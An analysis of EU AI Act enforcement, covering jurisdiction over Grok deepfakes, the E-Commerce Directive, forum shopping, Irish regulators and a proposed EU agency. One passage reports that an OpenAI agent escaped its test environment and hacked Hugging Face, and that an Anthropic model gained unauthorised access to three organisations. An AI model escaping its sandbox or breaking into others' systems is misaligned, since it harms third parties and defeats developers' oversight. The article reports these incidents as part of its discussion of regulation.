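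If Grok produced a fake nude of a woman in Spain, she might have a case under three EU laws, none of which puts a Spanish regulator in charge. The Commission would enforce two of them. According to the recitals of the EU's 2026 regulation, it may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Spanish prosecutors could still pursue the person who requested the image, because the AI Act's prohibitions do not rule out criminal proceedings.

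### Could the E-Commerce Directive block a host state?

An Irish start-up that sells its hiring tool by online subscription probably provides an information society service. If France ordered the tool off its market, the start-up might argue that France had breached Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive by restricting an Irish service without first asking Ireland to act. The argument would not work against the AI Office, because Article 3 restricts only member states.

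No court appears to have decided this question, and officials and scholars seem to have said little about it. The provisions of Regulation 2026/1744 that divide supervision do not mention the directive, so one has to infer the answer from the older texts and case law.

France can probably enforce the AI Act against a provider based in another member state without first going through that state. The country-of-origin principle protects providers from 27 different national laws, whereas the AI Act imposes largely the same duties across the EU. The Act is also the later and more specific law, with its own procedure for disputes between member states. If host states had to go through the home state first, Article 79 would work very differently for AI sold online than for AI sold in physical form.

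The start-up could cite the Airbnb ruling, in which the CJEU rejected Italian duties even though Italy said they helped to enforce an EU regulation. But Italy had created those duties itself, while France would be using powers that the AI Act requires it to give its authority. The ruling would be a stronger argument against, for example, a French law that made all AI providers join a national register.

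The start-up's better argument is that the AI Act does not exempt its own enforcement from Article 3 of the e-Commerce Directive. The directive expressly excludes data protection, but neither it nor the AI Act contains a similar exclusion for AI. In WebGroup, the CJEU also read the directive's coordinated field broadly enough to include criminal law.

If a court did apply Article 3, France might still be able to act, because an order against one named tool concerns a "given" service. It would have to follow the directive's procedure first and rely on one of its four permitted reasons. Discrimination in hiring fits those reasons less obviously than harm to children does. A cautious authority could reduce the risk by writing to the home state first.

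### Enforcement so far

For now, national authorities can mainly enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most duties for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The procedure for disputes between member states is therefore largely untested for AI.

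The Commission has moved faster on models. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions.

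OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relying on the Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

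The dispute is about what the Act covers rather than which regulator is in charge. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's systems is arguably operating in those conditions. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that may stem from the models' development. The exemption is still a serious obstacle to supervision by the AI Office if the model involved had never been on the market.

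The Court of Rome annulled the Italian fine because OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, but the subsidiary doesn't affect who handles this inquiry. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal proceedings could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

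## Can AI providers choose their regulator?

Forum shopping means choosing a place of establishment to get a preferred regulator. A company that opens an office in Dublin for the low corporate tax, the language or the engineers also gets Irish regulators, but this is not forum shopping if it would have chosen Dublin regardless of the regulator. Forum shopping also differs from competition between states, in which governments may use taxes, subsidies or light regulation to attract companies, because a company can shop for a regulator that has made no effort to attract it.

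When complaints against a company stall in Dublin, the remedy depends partly on why the company based itself there. If it came for low taxes, Ireland can make its regulator stricter without losing the company. If it came for a lenient regulator, it may move to another member state in response, which gives every state a reason to stay lenient.

Scholars sometimes treat forum shopping as an established fact. De Gregorio and Demková (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe’s Digital Rulebook*, list it among the failings of the GDPR's one-stop-shop. They also warn of "regulatory arbitrage" under the AI Act, where companies would exploit differences between national authorities. They do not name a company that has done either. The worry depends on four premises:

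- a provider can choose its supervisor,
- supervisors differ in rigour or capacity,
- providers choose with those differences in mind, and
- other authorities cannot correct the result.

### Where a provider still has a choice

The GDPR gives providers the most room to choose their regulator. A company's lead authority depends on where it puts its main or only EU establishment, and its reasons for choosing that country don't matter as long as the establishment is genuine. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning in the OpenAI case, a newcomer can make this choice while investigations are under way, which makes the DeepSeek hypothetical troubling.

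The AI Act removes most of a provider's ability to choose its regulator. If the maker of a hiring tool moves from Paris to Dublin, the French authority can still act against the tool in France, and the company can avoid that authority only by leaving the French market. The AI Office usually supervises a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model, wherever in the EU the company is based.

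Under the original Article 75, a corporate group might have argued that its model company in California and its chatbot company in Lisbon were separate providers, and that national authorities should therefore supervise the chatbot. The "same undertaking" wording in the 2026 amendment rules out that argument. A group that wants national supervision would now have to build its chatbot on a model from outside the group or sell the chatbot business. Few companies would do that just to change regulators, especially since they would then have as many as 27 supervisors instead of one.

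A provider outside the EU generally needs an authorised representative in the EU to offer a high-risk system or a general-purpose model there, and it can choose which member state the representative is based in. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the authorities, but its location does not give that state control of the case, so a provider gains little by choosing a lenient state.

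The choice of a notified body matters more. Notified bodies are organisations that member states authorise to assess whether products meet EU requirements. A provider can normally choose any notified body qualified for its type of system, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. A provider could therefore look for a lenient assessor in one country and sell in all the others.

Several rules limit the damage. Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance without an outside certificate. Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider may not submit the same application to several bodies at once, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. National authorities can also act against a dangerous system even if it has a certificate.

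Providers can also choose between national sandboxes, in which they develop or test a system under an authority's supervision before launch. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what it does there, though it remains liable for any damage. Member states must recognise participation in one another's sandboxes. A start-up could reasonably prefer the country with the most helpful scheme, but that choice affects the period before launch, and authorities elsewhere can still check the finished product.

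### How Ireland compares with other supervisors

National data protection authorities differ widely in how often they fine companies. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Country size explains only part of the difference. In 2025 Spain issued 324 fines averaging about €139,000, while Denmark's fines totalled €13,300, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

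Ireland looks severe when judged by the value of its fines rather than their number. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its fines at €530.8 million for that year and €4.04 billion since May 2018. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* gives the total for all national authorities that year, so Ireland accounted for nearly half. Almost all of Ireland's 2025 total came from one €530 million fine against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. In 2024, Ireland's fines totalled €652 million, 87% of it from decisions on LinkedIn and Meta, according to Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year* (2025).

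Little of this money has reached the Irish treasury. In 2025 the authority collected €125,000, all of it from a public education board in Dublin. According to noyb, quoted by PPC Land, Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. But the authority cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and companies such as TikTok appeal. In June 2026, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the authority was rethinking the order that accompanied the TikTok fine.

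Other countries have the same problem. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe. The low collection rate is therefore better evidence of litigation than of leniency by the Irish authority.

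The criticisms of delay and reluctance are stronger. noyb calculated in April 2021 that Ireland handled 99.93% of GDPR complaints without a decision. Zenner and Koomen still use this figure and describe the complaints as dismissed, which goes further than the title of noyb's own article. The Irish authority settles many complaints by agreement. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended this way and six in a formal decision. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but it does not establish whether the company broke the law or clarify for other companies what the law requires.

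Zenner and Koomen also cite the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation that has criticised the Data Protection Commission since at least 2021. The council claims that the authority has never completed an inquiry into Google. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before developing its PaLM 2 AI model. The authority does not appear to have announced a result, and Google has long since replaced the model.

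The authority has two open inquiries into X over Grok. One, opened in April 2025, concerns the use of Europeans' public posts to train the model, and the authority was still gathering information at the end of that year. The other, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February, concerns sexualised images of real people, including children, that Grok apparently generated without their consent.

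Informal pressure has produced quicker results. According to Fortune (2024), by September 2024 European privacy authorities had halted the European launch of Meta AI and made X stop training Grok on European users' data. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that in November 2026, after a request from the Irish authority, X suspended training on information its AI agent had gathered about other people. The Data Protection Commission also used informal pressure to obtain the promises on private messages that it announced in December, and several companies gave it commitments on sensitive data, such as health information.

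On this record, the Irish authority has not left AI companies alone. It can stop a practice within weeks, which matters when a company is about to train a model on data that it cannot easily remove afterwards. It has been much slower to decide whether past conduct was illegal. A company may be comfortable with this if it expects to negotiate over each new product and wait years for a ruling on earlier ones.

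Capacity explains some of the delay. The Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million, about €1 million more than the year before. New cases rose by 45% to 16,160, and many complainants used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of their submissions. Critics also question the authority's independence. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, including as a lobbyist, became one of the authority's three commissioners. noyb objected strongly, though the appointment alone does not show that the authority has treated Meta more gently.

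It is too early for a similar comparison under the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, which were due the previous August. Ireland has since divided supervision among 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). A new national body, which shares the name "AI Office" with the Commission's own office, will coordinate them. The government appointed its board in August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). Fifteen authorities can draw on more specialised knowledge than one, but each will need staff who understand AI.

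### Why AI companies settled in Ireland

Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and OpenAI all have Irish companies that deal with the Data Protection Commission, so much of the European AI market has the same lead authority for data protection. This pattern is consistent with companies seeking a lenient regulator, but also with their choosing Ireland for its low tax rate and because other technology companies were already there.

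Tax is a more convincing explanation for why the older companies chose Ireland, and PPC Land, a severe critic of Irish enforcement, gives it too. Google, Microsoft and Facebook set up there years before the one-stop-shop began in 2018, so they cannot have come for a lead authority that did not yet exist. They may have stayed partly because of it, but they have not left despite billions of euros in Irish fines, which suggests that other things keep them there. However, unpaid fines may be a poor test of whether a company would leave.

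OpenAI is a better test, because it founded its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, when Ireland's reputation was well known in the field. The ChatGPT data breach had happened only days earlier, but setting up a company usually takes longer than that to plan, and Dublin had obvious attractions for an American technology firm. No public document seems to show that OpenAI compared regulators before it decided. The company benefited from the choice in the Italian case, but that is weak evidence that it chose Ireland for that reason.

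Better evidence that companies seek lenient regulators would be internal advice that ranked authorities by leniency, or a company that moved its headquarters after its regulator became stricter. Neither has come to light for a large AI developer. During the 2021 dispute over the country-of-origin principle, several platforms argued for keeping a single home regulator, which shows that companies value dealing with one authority but not that they want a weak one.

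### Whether other authorities can correct the result

Under the GDPR, other authorities can correct a lead authority's decision much more easily than they can remedy a delay. In a 2025 case about a deleted Microsoft account, another authority objected to the Irish Data Protection Commission's draft decision, and the Irish regulator revised it until all the authorities concerned agreed. But other authorities cannot use this power until the lead authority has produced a draft. The deadlines that apply from April 2027 should help, and they will probably do more for users than investigating why a company chose Dublin.

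Under the AI Act, a strict national authority can protect its own market from systems under national supervision even if the provider's home authority does nothing. The Act puts the AI Office in charge of models and of most systems that companies build on their own models. Their providers therefore cannot choose between states, but no other authority can take over if the AI Office is slow or unwilling to act.

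It is doubtful that the AI Office has the capacity for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers over models began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit is only part of the Office, but it has to keep up with models that change every few months, and the Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies. By comparison, Zenner and Koomen would assign about 140 people to supervise 10 to 14 companies, though those staff would also enforce data laws. They also report that the AI Office and the Commission teams responsible for platforms have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

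Member states shaped the AI Office's powers during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. An early Council draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The next draft made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, but added stronger rights to inspect premises and question staff. The final law also leaves the decision to the Office. This change gave the Office more freedom and made it harder for others to force it to act.

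That freedom is a concern because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements. Zenner and Koomen point to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. In 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under that law after the United States threatened tariffs. In 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly ordered the delay of a fine against Google that officials had already prepared. Neither case involved the AI Act, but American companies make many of the models the AI Office supervises, so the same pressure could arise.

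National authorities are not necessarily better protected from pressure than the Commission. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, but *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* (Demková and De Gregorio, 2025) notes that EU law does not yet set the same standard for market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. A small country whose tax revenue depends on a few technology companies may also be easier to pressure.

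### Proposals for an independent EU agency

Several researchers have concluded that the EU should move enforcement out of the Commission. De Gregorio and Vicinanza, in *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*, consider a central enforcement body for especially important cases, alongside both closer cooperation between existing authorities and a general law to align their procedures. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, has proposed an agency that could take over the Commission's powers over platforms and general-purpose AI models. The think tank's members include several of the companies the agency would supervise.

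Zenner and Koomen offer the most detailed plan. They would start in 2027 with a forum in which existing regulators coordinate their work. During the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, an existing agency that manages health and digital programmes would become a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's enforcement teams. It would investigate and fine the largest platforms and AI companies, and fees on those companies would fund part of its work. The Commission would still decide which companies fall under the strictest rules. In the long term, Zenner and Koomen want treaty changes to give such agencies a firmer legal basis.

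The main legal objection to an EU AI agency comes from the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* ruling, which prevents the EU from giving agencies wide discretion over policy. The Court relaxed this in 2014 by allowing the EU's financial markets authority to use powers that the law had precisely defined, and in 2024 the EU created an anti-money-laundering authority that can penalise companies directly. An AI agency with similarly narrow powers could probably survive a legal challenge. But deciding whether a developer has done enough about the risk of losing control of a model requires a lot of judgement, and a court might find it harder to treat that as merely applying technical rules.

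There are also political objections. Ireland has defended its role as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities. Governments are reluctant to pay for new EU bodies. Commission officials argue that the people who write the rules and those who enforce them benefit from working together. This is plausible for a law as new as the AI Act, where each case raises questions that the legislators did not settle.

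Zenner and Koomen expect foreign governments to stop threatening retaliation once the Commission can no longer halt a case. This is optimistic, because a government could still demand changes to the law or to the new agency's budget or leadership. Their plan is weakest on the GDPR, where companies have the most choice of regulator. The agency could take over a cross-border case only after the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had failed, and Zenner and Koomen themselves complain that the Commission hesitates to confront member states.

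The AI Act already requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency.
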